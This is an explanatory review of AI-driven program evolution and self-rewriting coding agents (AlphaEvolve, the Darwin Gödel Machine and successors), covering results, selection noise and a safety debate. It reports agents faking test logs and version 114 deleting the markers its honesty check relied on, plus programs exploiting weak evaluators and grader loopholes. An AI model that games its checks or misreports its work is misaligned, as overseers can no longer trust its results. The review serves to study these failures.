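AlphaEvolve has to improve its best programs without losing the other kinds from its store. It combines ideas from MAP-Elites with islands, which are sub-populations that evolve mostly apart, so that one successful family of programs can't take over every island at once. Novikov and colleagues also found that using several scores often improved the score they cared about. They suggest that programs that excel on different scores work in different ways, which gives the language model more varied examples to learn from.

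### Packing 26 circles in a square

One of AlphaEvolve's test problems is to place 26 circles in a square of side 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A solution consists of 78 numbers: two coordinates and a radius for each circle. The evaluator checks that every circle lies inside the square and that, for each of the 325 pairs of circles, the centres are at least as far apart as the sum of the two radii. If a solution passes, its score is the sum of the radii.

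A crude starting program could return five rows of five circles with a radius of 0.1, whose radii add up to 2.5. The last circle, with a radius of 0.1 × (√2 − 1), or about 0.041, fits in a gap between four others, so the program scores 2.541. An invented run might continue as follows.

| Program | Parent | Edit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | Start: a grid of 25 circles and one small one | 2.541 |
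| B | A | Stagger the rows | 2.48 |
| C | B | Calculate the best radii for the given centres | 2.59 |
| D | C | Keep nudging the centres, and undo any change that lowers the total | 2.63 |

The edit in program C works because the radii are easy to choose once the centres are fixed. If the centres of two circles are 0.3 apart, their radii can add up to at most 0.3. All the conditions have this simple form, so linear programming, a standard method, finds the best radii exactly. Program B scores lower than its parent, but a store that keeps different kinds of layout may retain it, and program D descends from it.

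Program D searches for a packing instead of describing one. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues call this approach search mode in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (2025), and they used it whenever they only wanted a good solution. Each evolved program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best solution found so far. A call to a language model is slow and expensive, but the program it writes can test millions of candidates using little compute. Early in a run, selection tends to favour programs that make large improvements to a poor solution, and later it favours programs that refine a good one.

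AlphaEvolve reached a total of 2.63586 for the 26 circles, compared with a previous record of 2.634.

### Results in mathematics

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices (tables of numbers). The school method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 by 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice handles the 4 by 4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. Novikov and colleagues report a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers, the first improvement in this setting in 56 years. The saving compounds when the method is applied to blocks of larger matrices. Multiplying two 1,024 by 1,024 matrices takes five levels of blocks, so the new method needs (48/49)⁵, or about 90%, of the multiplications in Strassen's.

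AlphaEvolve found this method by improving a standard program that uses gradient descent to search for multiplication methods. Over 15 edits, the language models changed how the program chose its initial values, added random noise, and added a penalty for numbers not close to integers or half-integers. The evaluator ran each version from several random starts and rounded the results to get exact methods. It scored each version by the fewest multiplications in any method it found and by how often it reached that number. Across 54 matrix sizes, AlphaEvolve improved on the best known method for 14, matched it for 38 and fell short for two.

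Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It matched the best known solutions on most of them and improved on several, and the researchers also report where it fell short. Preparing a problem usually took no more than a few hours. They think AlphaEvolve is good at finding results that someone could already have reached with existing mathematics, given enough time to combine standard ideas, but is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

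Human advice made a large difference. One problem asked for a small Nikodym set, which is a set of points on a finite q by q grid such that every grid point lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out on the order of q log q points. The researchers then told it that a set could leave out about q^(3/2) points, which is far more when q is large. AlphaEvolve immediately began to find sets that left out on the order of q^(3/2) points, and later reached the size they had mentioned.

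The evolved programs also exploited weak evaluators. For example, if a function must never be negative but the evaluator checks it only at certain points, a program can score well with a function that is negative between those points.

### A better optimiser for the matrix exponent

Multiplying two n by n matrices takes roughly n^ω steps when n is large, and nobody knows the smallest possible exponent ω. The school method gives 3, and Strassen's gives about 2.81. In August 2026, AlphaEvolve helped lower the best upper bound from 2.371339 to 2.371177 (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*). This reduction is comparable in size to most of the improvements of the past 40 years.

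The proof relies on a large optimisation problem, and every valid solution to it gives an upper bound on ω. Dupont and colleagues improved the solution in two stages.

| Stage | Bound on ω | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Previous best | 2.371339 | – |
| New gradient-based optimiser | about 2.371242 | 0.000097 |
| The same optimiser, edited by AlphaEvolve | 2.371177 | 0.000065 |

The researchers' own gradient-based program accounts for about 60% of the total reduction. They rewrote the problem to run in parallel on graphics processors, which let them optimise nearly 7 million numbers instead of about 25,000. AlphaEvolve then edited this program, and each version ran for about five hours on one processor. The researchers recalculated the final result with exact fractions so that rounding errors could not produce a false bound.

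Each new version started from the best solution its parent had found, so a long lineage accumulated many hours of optimisation. Some of the remaining 40% may therefore come from the extra time rather than better code. Dupont and colleagues do not report how well the original optimiser would have done with the same extra time.

Selection and gradient descent worked together here. Selection changed the program's text, which has no gradient, and the program ran gradient descent to adjust the numbers inside it.

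In these results, AlphaEvolve finds constructions, such as a packing or a set of points, which may still need a proof. For one problem, Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to find a general construction. Deep Think, a reasoning system, then proved that it worked, and AlphaProof turned the proof into a form that a computer could check. Only the first step used AlphaEvolve's evolutionary search. A proof found by an AI system is therefore evidence for selection only if the system is reported to have found it through such a search.

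### Testing what selection adds

Novikov and colleagues tested the value of evolution by comparing AlphaEvolve with a version that gave the model the same starting program every time, instead of drawing parents from the store. With equal budgets and three runs per setting, this version did worse than the full system on matrix multiplication and on the kissing number problem, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one. Since this version could not build on earlier programs at all, the test does not show whether the choice of which programs to build on matters.

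*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) came closer to isolating that choice. It compared two simple methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, whose code is not public.

- **Plain sampling** gives the model the same prompt many times and keeps the best program.
- **Sampling with feedback** produces 20 programs at a time. Each new prompt includes three programs from the previous batch, with their scores. The three are chosen at random from those that ran successfully, so a higher score does not make a program more likely to be built on. After ten batches, the method starts again from nothing.

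Every method had the same short problem statement and $20 per problem for calls to Gemini 2.5 models. The table shows the best result on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems.

| Problem | Better if | ShinkaEvolve | Plain sampling | Sampling with feedback | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.505 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8962 |
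| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | Lower | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3809 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1584 |
| Ratio of distances, 16 points | Lower | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88926 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | Higher | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |
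| Packing 26 circles | Higher | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |

Plain sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sampling with feedback did so on six. AlphaEvolve's results are only a reference point, because its budget is unknown and probably much larger, and its prompts contained more expert knowledge.

ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so these counts are uncertain. In a separate test on circle packing, it found its best solution in one of three runs with the short problem statement. A system that succeeds a third of the time will usually fail in a single run. Repeating the runs could raise or lower the counts.

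The small budget matters most on the kissing number problem. Mathematicians already knew an arrangement of 592 spheres, and none of the $20 searches got beyond 438. Selection may help more in a long search that has already found the easy improvements. Gideoni and colleagues, however, expect their conclusion to hold for larger budgets. They cite a 2026 study by Tsoukalas and colleagues, who spent hundreds of dollars per experiment on proofs of open theorems and found a very simple evolutionary method competitive with AlphaEvolve.

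The same pattern appeared on other tasks. On ten programming-contest problems, with 50 programs per problem, both sampling methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. In ten machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, sampling with feedback beat AIDE, a system built for such competitions, on six, while plain sampling matched or beat it on only two. Almost every first attempt in these competitions produced errors, so both sampling methods needed an added debugging step.

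At this budget, any benefit from selection was too small to distinguish from the differences between runs. Sampling with feedback also allows some selection, because the model receives the scores of the three programs and can imitate the best.

### The wording of the problem

ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing contains expert hints, such as placing larger circles near the centre and using particular optimisation tools. With these hints, it found its best packing in all three runs, but in only one without them. The same hints lowered the scores of the sampling methods, from 2.632 to 2.626 for plain sampling and from 2.636 to 2.621 for sampling with feedback. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that someone wrote the hints to correct ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes. Comparing systems that each use their own prompt can therefore measure the quality of the hints more than that of the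 search.

Changing the problem had a larger effect. The uncertainty inequality concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. It limits how close to the origin both can stop taking negative values. The programs search for polynomial coefficients that give a good bound. AlphaEvolve lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and every method in the table reached 0.3521.

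Gideoni and colleagues then allowed the polynomial more terms and rescaled it to reduce numerical errors. With the same $20, ShinkaEvolve and both sampling methods reached 0.3482. Changing the problem statement therefore improved the result about twenty times as much as AlphaEvolve had with the old statement. None of the three systems could have made this change, because the evaluator fixed the form of the solution.

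The evidence for this conclusion comes mainly from one problem. In three further tests, the researchers restricted the possible solutions, for example by allowing a step function only ten steps. All the methods got worse by similar amounts, which shows that a narrow problem statement can limit any search. The tests do not show how often a better problem statement is available.

### What changes during a run

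A final score does not show whether a system found a new algorithm or adjusted the constants of an old one. To find out, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues collected 121 complete runs in a dataset called EvoTrace (*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, 2026). The runs last 100 rounds each and use four systems, including ShinkaEvolve, and five language models. They cover six mathematical problems and ten programming-contest problems.

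In the median run, about 30% of the lines that the models added had been deleted earlier in the same lineage. In one run, a program for the Heilbronn problem contained a cooling rate of 0.99992, which controls how quickly a random search settles down. The model changed it to 0.99988, restored the old value a few rounds later, then deleted and restored it once more. The typical gap between deletion and return was five rounds.

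The main text describes the restored lines as exact copies, but according to the appendix, the 30% also includes lines that differ only in their numbers, and changes to comments or spacing. Restoring a line can also be sensible if deleting it was a mistake. The share of restored lines rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs. Some of this rise is expected because the list of deleted lines that a new line can match keeps growing.

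Pelleriti and colleagues also had a language model sort every edit into nine types. They compared its labels with a person's on 200 edits and found substantial agreement. Adjusting constants was the most common type of edit, but other types were more likely to raise the score.

| Type of edit | Number | Odds ratio for a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or removing an outside software library | 104 | 3.58 |
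| Doing the same calculation faster | 464 | 1.61 |
| Replacing a core part of the algorithm | 1,075 | 1.55 |

If other edits raised the score 20% of the time, edits with an odds ratio of 3.58 would raise it about 47% of the time, and edits with an odds ratio of 1.55 about 28%. The figure for software libraries is the least reliable, because this was the only type for which the model's labels did not agree well with the person's. About two-thirds of the edits had more than one label. One edit, for example, imported two libraries and replaced the algorithm, so its gain counts for both types.

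### How much constant tuning can recover

To measure how much of the progress came from better constants, the researchers took 36 programs from the middle of runs and kept their structure fixed. A language model picked up to eight constants in each program. Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to predict which values to try next, then tested 24 settings. The tuning improved 22 programs, left eight unchanged and made six worse.

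For 15 of the programs, the researchers compared the tuned version with the best program from the whole evolutionary run. The tuned version matched or beat it in 13 cases. In the most extreme case, a full run on the Heilbronn problem reached 0.521, while tuning a program from the middle of the same run gave 0.886.

An engineer could therefore stop many runs on mathematical problems early and tune the constants with a method that uses less compute. But evolution had produced the programs that were tuned, so the experiment does not show that tuning could replace the early part of a run.

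Pelleriti and colleagues also tested how much each breakthrough depended on luck. For 36 cases in which a run had found a new best program, they gave a model the same prompt ten more times. The new programs almost never matched the original, and their median score was 76% of the original's. They conclude that the gain is broadly reproducible, but whether 76% is a gain at all depends on the parent program's score. On circle packing, the plain grid at the start already earns 96% of the record total, so a program with 76% would be worse than the starting grid.

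### Overfitting to the public tests

In the programming contests, a system can see its score on public test cases, but the organisers rank programs on hidden ones. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the programs from 30 combinations of system and problem on the hidden tests. By their count, the final program scored higher than the starting program on both sets of tests in nine cases. In another nine, it improved on the public tests but got worse on the hidden ones. In the other twelve, the hidden score did not change.

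Some of the losses were a few rating points, but others were large. On one contest problem, OpenEvolve, another of the four systems, gained 1,606 points on the hidden tests, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 despite a better public score. These are single runs, so they are weak evidence about which system overfits more.

Selection causes overfitting even if no program contains a deliberate trick. Suppose a search produces 100 equally good programs, and the choice of public cases shifts their scores at random, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The program with the highest public score will look about 25 points better than it is. This error grows as the search tests more programs.

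The usual precaution is to keep some cases out of the search. When Google's engineers evolved a rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres, they scored candidates on past workloads in a simulator, then tested the winner on recent workloads that the search had not used. When deployed, the rule recovered an average of 0.7% of the computing capacity of Google's whole fleet that would otherwise have gone to waste. To speed up a calculation used to train Gemini, they searched on half of the cases and tested on the other half.

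### Language model edits without selection

The repetition in EvoTrace could come from selection, which sends the model back to a few successful programs, but language models' edits can also reduce diversity without selection. Gurkan and colleagues had language models make chains of 300 edits with no selection, and diversity still collapsed. The programs controlled an agent on a grid, in a small language with commands such as "turn left" and tests such as "is there a wall ahead?" Two programs counted as having the same structure if they differed only in which commands or tests they used, for example turning right instead of left.

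| Source of edits | Different programs per chain | Different structures per chain |
|---|---|---|
| Random change | About 270 | About 143 |
| Language model, most varied of four prompts | 269 | 140 |
| Language model, "minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
| Language model, "a small mutation" | 52 | 1.7 |

The random edits replaced a randomly chosen part of the program with a newly generated one. They started from the same programs as the language model chains and used the same programming language, so the language allowed plenty of variety. Across 50 differently worded prompts, the median language model chain visited only about 10 structures. Many chains ended by alternating between two programs.

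The prompt that produced the most variety asked for "exploratory modifications", and it was one of only a few that kept producing new structures. The researchers could not predict these results from the wording, since prompts with similar meanings often performed very differently. Variety also depended on the model. In single chains, Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as 6 programs with one structure, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 programs with 225 structures. Both models with optional reasoning produced more variety when it was switched on.

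The study measured only the form of the programs, not what they could do. Random change was therefore not necessarily the better method, since a random edit can be new but useless. The chains also differ from AlphaEvolve, which shows its model several past programs with their scores, so they don't measure how often AlphaEvolve's edits repeat.

### Repairs for repetition

Developers have tried several ways to keep a search from repeating itself, but few experiments have measured them one at a time.

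Islands keep different families of programs from competing directly. AlphaEvolve uses them in its store of programs, but Novikov and colleagues removed the whole evolutionary process in their test, so the result doesn't show what the islands contribute. Gideoni and colleagues gave ShinkaEvolve five islands, and sampling with feedback, which has no islands, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems.

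ShinkaEvolve also rejects new programs that are too similar to existing ones. Pelleriti and colleagues found that deleted lines returned in all four systems, including this one. A filter that compares whole programs may miss the problem, because a program can be new overall and still contain many lines that its ancestors had dropped. Pelleriti and colleagues suggest filters that keep a record of deleted lines, or prompts that show the model what has already been removed in the parent program's lineage, but they have not tested either.

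**Training the model during the search** could make its proposals less repetitive. Surina and colleagues use reinforcement learning to keep updating the language model as it proposes programs. Novikov and colleagues mention this work but consider the benefit at AlphaEvolve's scale an open question. Such training could also increase repetition, since GRPO tended to concentrate a model on a few successful ways of answering.

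In EvoTrace, Pelleriti and colleagues compared two ways of using the same model on one contest problem. When the model edited parts of a program, 20% of the changed lines brought back a deleted line with different numbers, compared with 2% when it rewrote the whole program each time. Georgiev and colleagues found that a run using only the most capable model sometimes did worse than one that occasionally used a cheaper model as well. They think the cheaper model's ideas were usually weaker but added variety. On one of their easier problems, the cheaper model needed about twice as many calls as the expensive one but was still the most economical choice, beating the published bound for a few dollars. On the harder Nikodym problem, it did not find the most elaborate constructions.

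## The Darwin Gödel Machine and agents that rewrite themselves

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues built in 2025, a coding agent edits its own code, whereas AlphaEvolve rewrites only other programs. The agent's code lets its language model run commands and change files. After 80 rounds of editing, the best version of the agent solved 50% of the tasks it was tested on from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems in Python projects. The first version solved 20% with the same language model.

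The name comes from the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can prove this for a realistic coding agent, because a new tool may help one language model and hinder another. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the proof with a test. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that a perfect checker is impossible even in theory if the agents it checks can refer to themselves. The proof constructs a program that runs the checker on itself, then performs badly if approved and well if not. A checker can still reject every harmful change, but only if it also rejects some helpful ones.

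### One round of self-modification

1. Start the archive with a single simple agent. It has one tool for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files.
2. Choose a parent from the archive.
3. Give a second language model, o1, the parent's record of a task it failed. The model suggests one general improvement and describes it as a programming task.
4. Have the parent carry out this task on its own code, which produces a new version.
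5. Test the new version on 10 programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
6. Add it to the archive if it can still edit code, whatever its score. Otherwise discard it.

Any agent in the archive can become a parent unless it has a perfect score. Its chance is proportional to

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where s is its score and n is the number of its working offspring. The first factor favours high scores and the second favours agents that the search has not yet tried much. With three agents in the archive, the chances might be as follows.

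| Score | Working offspring | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 24% |
| 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 65% |
| 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 11% |

The agent can change its tools, instructions and the order of its steps. It cannot change the language model, the tests, the step that suggests improvements, or the outer loop that chooses parents and maintains the archive. The objective is therefore fixed, although Zhang and colleagues describe the search as open-ended.

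### Gains and controls

On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the tasks used during the search and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about the same on both sets, so some of the extra gain on the smaller set probably comes from choosing the winning agent by its score there.

Zhang and colleagues ran three controls. The first had no archive and always modified the latest working version. The second used the original agent to make all the edits, so improvements to the agents did not improve the editing. The third always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent, as does the similar system in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025).

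| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Original agent makes all edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its lead there is unlikely to be luck. But the systems did not have equal budgets. A run on SWE-bench Verified took about two weeks and $22,000 with the full system, compared with $10,000 for each of the first two controls. Better agents also tend to cost more to run. The control with the original editor stopped improving early, so more money might not have closed the gap, but the experiment can't show whether it would have.

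The improvements partly carried over to other settings. The best agent evolved on SWE-bench Verified scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, while the starting agent solved 19.0%. The best agent evolved on Polyglot beat the starting agent by only 1.3 and 1.2 points when run with two other models.

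SWE-bench Verified has since lost its value as a test. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had announced that February that models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training, and that many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The starting agent used the same model as its descendants, so prior exposure alone does not explain the rise from 20% to 50%. But that exposure makes 50% a poor measure of how well the agent would handle unfamiliar problems.

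### A lineage with two dips

The best agent on SWE-bench Verified descends from versions with fairly ordinary improvements. One early edit let the agent try a task up to three times, starting again if it had changed nothing or only test files. Another let it view selected lines instead of a whole file. Later versions produced several solutions and used a language model to choose among them.

In rounds 4 and 56 along this line, the new version scored lower than its parent. Both weaker versions stayed in the archive, and they eventually had a descendant that beat all its ancestors. A search that always built on the best agent would have gone back to the parent each time. The archive also allowed different attempts at the same idea. Several versions tried to make file editing more precise, and many later agents descended from number 24, which did so by replacing an exact piece of text.

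Zhang and colleagues regard the weaker ancestors as stepping stones, but some may instead have been good agents with unlucky scores. If an agent has a 30% chance of solving each of 60 tasks, its score varies by about 6 points from one test to the next. An archive helps in either case because it doesn't discard an agent after one bad result.

### False reports of tests

When the record of an agent's work became very long, its language model sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool's output without using the tool. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes one case in which an agent wrote a false log of its code passing tests it had never run. The log became part of the text the agent was working from, so the agent continued as if the tests had passed.

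Zhang and colleagues tried to remove this fault by selecting against it. They gave each version three tasks and scored it from 0 to 2 for avoiding false reports and using its tools. Their check relied on special markers that the program added to the record when the agent used a tool. The search ran for 150 rounds and produced two promising versions.

- Version 96 scored 1.67. Its ancestors had improved the logging, and the search then tried remedies such as deleting invented tool output.
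- Version 114 scored a perfect 2.0, only two edits after the starting agent. It had removed the markers, against instructions, so the check no longer found anything wrong.

As with the digital organisms that played dead, selection rewarded the result of the test rather than the behaviour behind it. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, which reduced such gaming but did not prevent it. They found the problem because the archive stores every change to every version, so they could see which edit had produced the perfect score. Sakana AI acknowledges that this case was easy to detect and that preventing such behaviour needs more work.

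### Judging a version by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent better at programming tasks will also be better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that this is often wrong, since a high-scoring agent may produce weaker descendants than a lower-scoring one. Their method therefore scores an agent by pooling its test results with those of all its descendants.

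Suppose each agent takes 20 tests.

| Agent | Its own passes | Passes of its two offspring | Pooled success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 of 20 | 4 and 5 | 21 of 60, or 35% |
| B | 8 of 20 | 11 and 13 | 32 of 60, or 53% |

The Darwin Gödel Machine would favour A, because both have two offspring and A has the higher score. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour B. Because a rate based on few tests is uncertain, it draws a plausible rate at random for each agent, with a wider spread when there are fewer results, and picks the agent with the highest draw. It also tests agents on one task at a time, so it can stop testing a version that keeps failing.

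In the researchers' experiments, the pooled rate correlated with an agent's later productivity at 0.78 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.63 on Polyglot. The scores that guided the two earlier methods had correlations between 0.27 and 0.44. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) suggests that the problem depends on the type of task. It reports that the existing selection rule identified the agent with the most room to improve in more than 55% of cases on coding tasks, but less often than the 25% expected by chance on general tasks.

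The best agent from the Huxley-Gödel Machine scored 56.7% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 53.3% for the best agent from either earlier method. The Huxley-Gödel Machine also used 2.38 times fewer processor hours. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), which compares these systems, notes that the score comes from a set of 60 tasks. The lead is therefore two tasks, which makes the saving in computation the stronger result.

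*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* also lists a 2026 system that scored 93.3% on Polyglot, compared with 38.0% for the Darwin Gödel Machine. But that system used a newer language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which may explain much of the gap. Only comparisons with the same model and budget can show the effect of the search.

### Changing the improvement procedure

Skill at programming helps an agent rewrite its own code, but skill at writing poetry would not. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem by putting a task agent and a meta agent in one editable program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent modifies both the task agent and itself. The system can therefore change how it looks for improvements, a step that was fixed in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

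On Polyglot, with the same model settings and 80 rounds, this extra freedom brought no advantage. Hyperagents scored 26.7% on the full benchmark, compared with 30.7% for the Darwin Gödel Machine, although Hyperagents started from a simpler agent that scored 8.4%.

The difference was larger when agents predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and when they wrote reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median scores on new tasks, from five runs of 100 rounds each.

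| Method | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| The same, adapted by hand to each field | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |

Part of the gain on paper decisions came simply from learning the correct answer format, because the starting agent had scored zero by using the wrong one. Hyperagents were not significantly better than the version that people had adapted by hand, but they did not need manual adaptation.

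Some of what the meta agents learned was general, such as adding a lasting memory and a record of performance. Zhang and colleagues moved the meta agents to a new field, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems, and kept them fixed while they produced new task agents. These task agents were much better than those produced by the original meta agent, which had made almost no progress in 50 rounds.

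The language model, the tasks and, in the main experiments, the method for choosing parents stayed fixed. The researchers therefore do not claim to have shown self-improvement that accelerates or continues without limit. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which part of the evaluation standard also changes. A reviewer agent assesses the coding agent's work before the full test, and the two agents evolve together.

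It is hard to show that a system has become better at improving, not just better at its tasks. The cleanest test is to give an old improver and a new one the same starting agent and compare what they produce. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) describes such a test of the system AIDE², with three runs for each improver. The results were inconclusive, with the agent that the system had discovered ending at 0.780 and the one that people had designed ending at 0.782.

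*Predict Before You Modify* (2026) trains a model to predict the effect of a change before the agent makes it, in order to avoid wasted edits. Over 40 rounds on coding tasks, new versions had an average success rate of 17.0% with Hyperagents and 29.5% with the predictor. But revising each draft once raised the Hyperagents rate to 29.3% without a predictor. With both predictions and the revision step, the rate was 36.5%, so the predictions added about seven points.

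### When noise chooses the winner

All these systems depend on test scores that vary between attempts, because a language model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. If an old version has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks and a new version has a 52% chance, the new version will score two points higher on average.

1. Each version's score varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 points.
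2. The difference between two scores varies more, with a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points.
3. The real gain of 2 points is small compared with 7. The new version scores higher in about 58% of comparisons, lower in 36%, and the same in the rest.
4. A change that makes the agent two points worse has the opposite odds, so it scores higher 36% of the time.

If half of the proposed changes improve the agent by two points and half make it two points worse, accepting every change that scores higher will let in 58 helpful changes for every 36 harmful ones, so about 38% of the accepted changes make the agent worse. Detecting the two-point gain with an 80% chance and the usual 5% risk of a false alarm would require about 9,800 task attempts per version. At the 2025 price of $350 for 60 SWE-bench tasks, that would cost about $57,000 per version, more than twice the cost of the entire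 run.

Real tests are usually less noisy than this, since a task that an agent always solves or always fails adds no variation. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, measured standard deviations between 1.0 and 4.5 points on four benchmarks. With a standard deviation of 3 points, the better version in the example would still score higher only about 68% of the time.

Zeng and colleagues studied seven methods and six language models. The methods keep the model fixed and evolve its prompts, memory, written instructions (called skills) or the program around it. Zeng and colleagues argue that such methods often stall even when some proposals are good, because the tests are too noisy to identify them.

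To check that good proposals existed, they generated 100 skills and tested each one 16 times on 10 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. A randomly chosen skill gave a success rate of 49.2%, and choosing the best skill for each task gave 61.8%. Most of that gap would have appeared even if all the skills had been equally good, because the highest of 100 noisy scores tends to be inflated by luck. About 3.3 percentage points of the gap reflected real differences between skills.

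A second test, on another set of 100 skills, checked whether common selection rules could find the better ones. Given one attempt per task, choosing the higher score picked the better of two skills 49.7% of the time, no better than a coin toss. Two published methods that used two attempts were right 48.6% of the time, and language models that read the whole record of an attempt were right 45% to 49% of the time.

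The errors also build up over a run. Zeng and colleagues retested every version from 16 runs of two methods. The agents had improved by 6.9 to 9.0 points on the scores used during the search, but in the retests the change ranged from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 0.4.

Some published gains are far too large to be noise, so the researchers examined those separately by adding one sentence from the evolved instructions to the original agent. In the median case, that sentence reproduced 90% of the gain. It usually exploited a weakness in the test, such as a grader that accepted only one answer format. When the researchers repaired the tests, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. A noisy search can find a loophole more easily than a real improvement because a loophole raises the score on many tasks at once.

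The study did not include the Darwin Gödel Machine, and its evidence about selecting individual candidates comes only from Terminal-Bench. The Darwin Gödel Machine's 30-point rise on SWE-bench Verified is too large to be chance, and its score also doubled on Polyglot, so a loophole in one benchmark is unlikely to explain the gains. Noise matters more for the individual steps and for small differences between methods, such as the Huxley-Gödel Machine's lead of two tasks. Zeng and colleagues also leave open whether the problem affects systems such as AlphaEvolve, where a program often gets the same score every time.

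### The dispute over safety

Sheth and colleagues argue that open-ended systems are hard to make safe because they are unpredictable by definition. Under Hughes and colleagues' definition, such a system must always go on to produce something that today's observer can predict less well, so nobody can check all its products in advance. For instance, a system that makes scientific discoveries might eventually produce the recipe for a dangerous virus, and its early discoveries would give little warning.

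Testing the system at the start does not solve this, because the results go out of date as the system changes. Components that are safe on their own can also interact in unsafe ways. Sheth and colleagues conclude that speed, novelty and safety can't all be high at once, so developers have to limit one of them. In drug discovery they would limit speed and novelty to leave time for checks, while in art they might accept more risk.

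The argument applies only partly to the 2025 Darwin Gödel Machine. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and distinguished systems that improve against a fixed outside test from those that also change the criteria or the machinery of improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine belongs to the first group, as does nearly all the work they surveyed. Its tests give people some idea of what selection will favour, though version 114 shows that selection may favour something they didn't want. The concern about outdated tests applies fully, since a safety check on one version is weak evidence about a descendant with different code.

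The builders reply that they can contain a system without predicting what it will do. Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in an isolated environment with time limits and restricted network access, and let it change only its own Python code. They report no harmful or malicious behaviour. This is a good answer for an agent that stays in its sandbox, because the limits hold whatever code it writes. It does not help once people use what the system produces outside the sandbox, such as a new drug or a coding agent working in a company.

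They also disagree about whether people can trace what happened. Sheth and colleagues argue that small early changes can have large later effects, which makes results hard to reproduce or explain. Zhang and colleagues, who built the system, point to the archive, which let them find the edit that defeated their check. But that edit was only the second in its line, and the system produced fewer than six versions a day. Zhang and colleagues also warn that repeated self-modification could make the code too complicated for people to understand.

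Another reply is that self-improvement could make agents safer, if the tests rewarded honesty or transparency as well as programming skill. Version 96 gives this some support, because it reduced false reports without cheating. WinBuzzer's *Sakana AI Opens Lab For Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that Sakana AI plans to build verifiable safeguards into such systems from the start and to publish negative results. Zhang and colleagues are confident that their experiments were never unsafe, but accept that larger versions could be unsafe.

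The Darwin Gödel Machine paper suggests giving future systems a part that the agent cannot modify and that can evaluate and stop the rest. That part would also need to protect the information it relies on. In the experiment with false reports, the checking code was hidden from the agents, but version 114 could still delete the markers it looked for.
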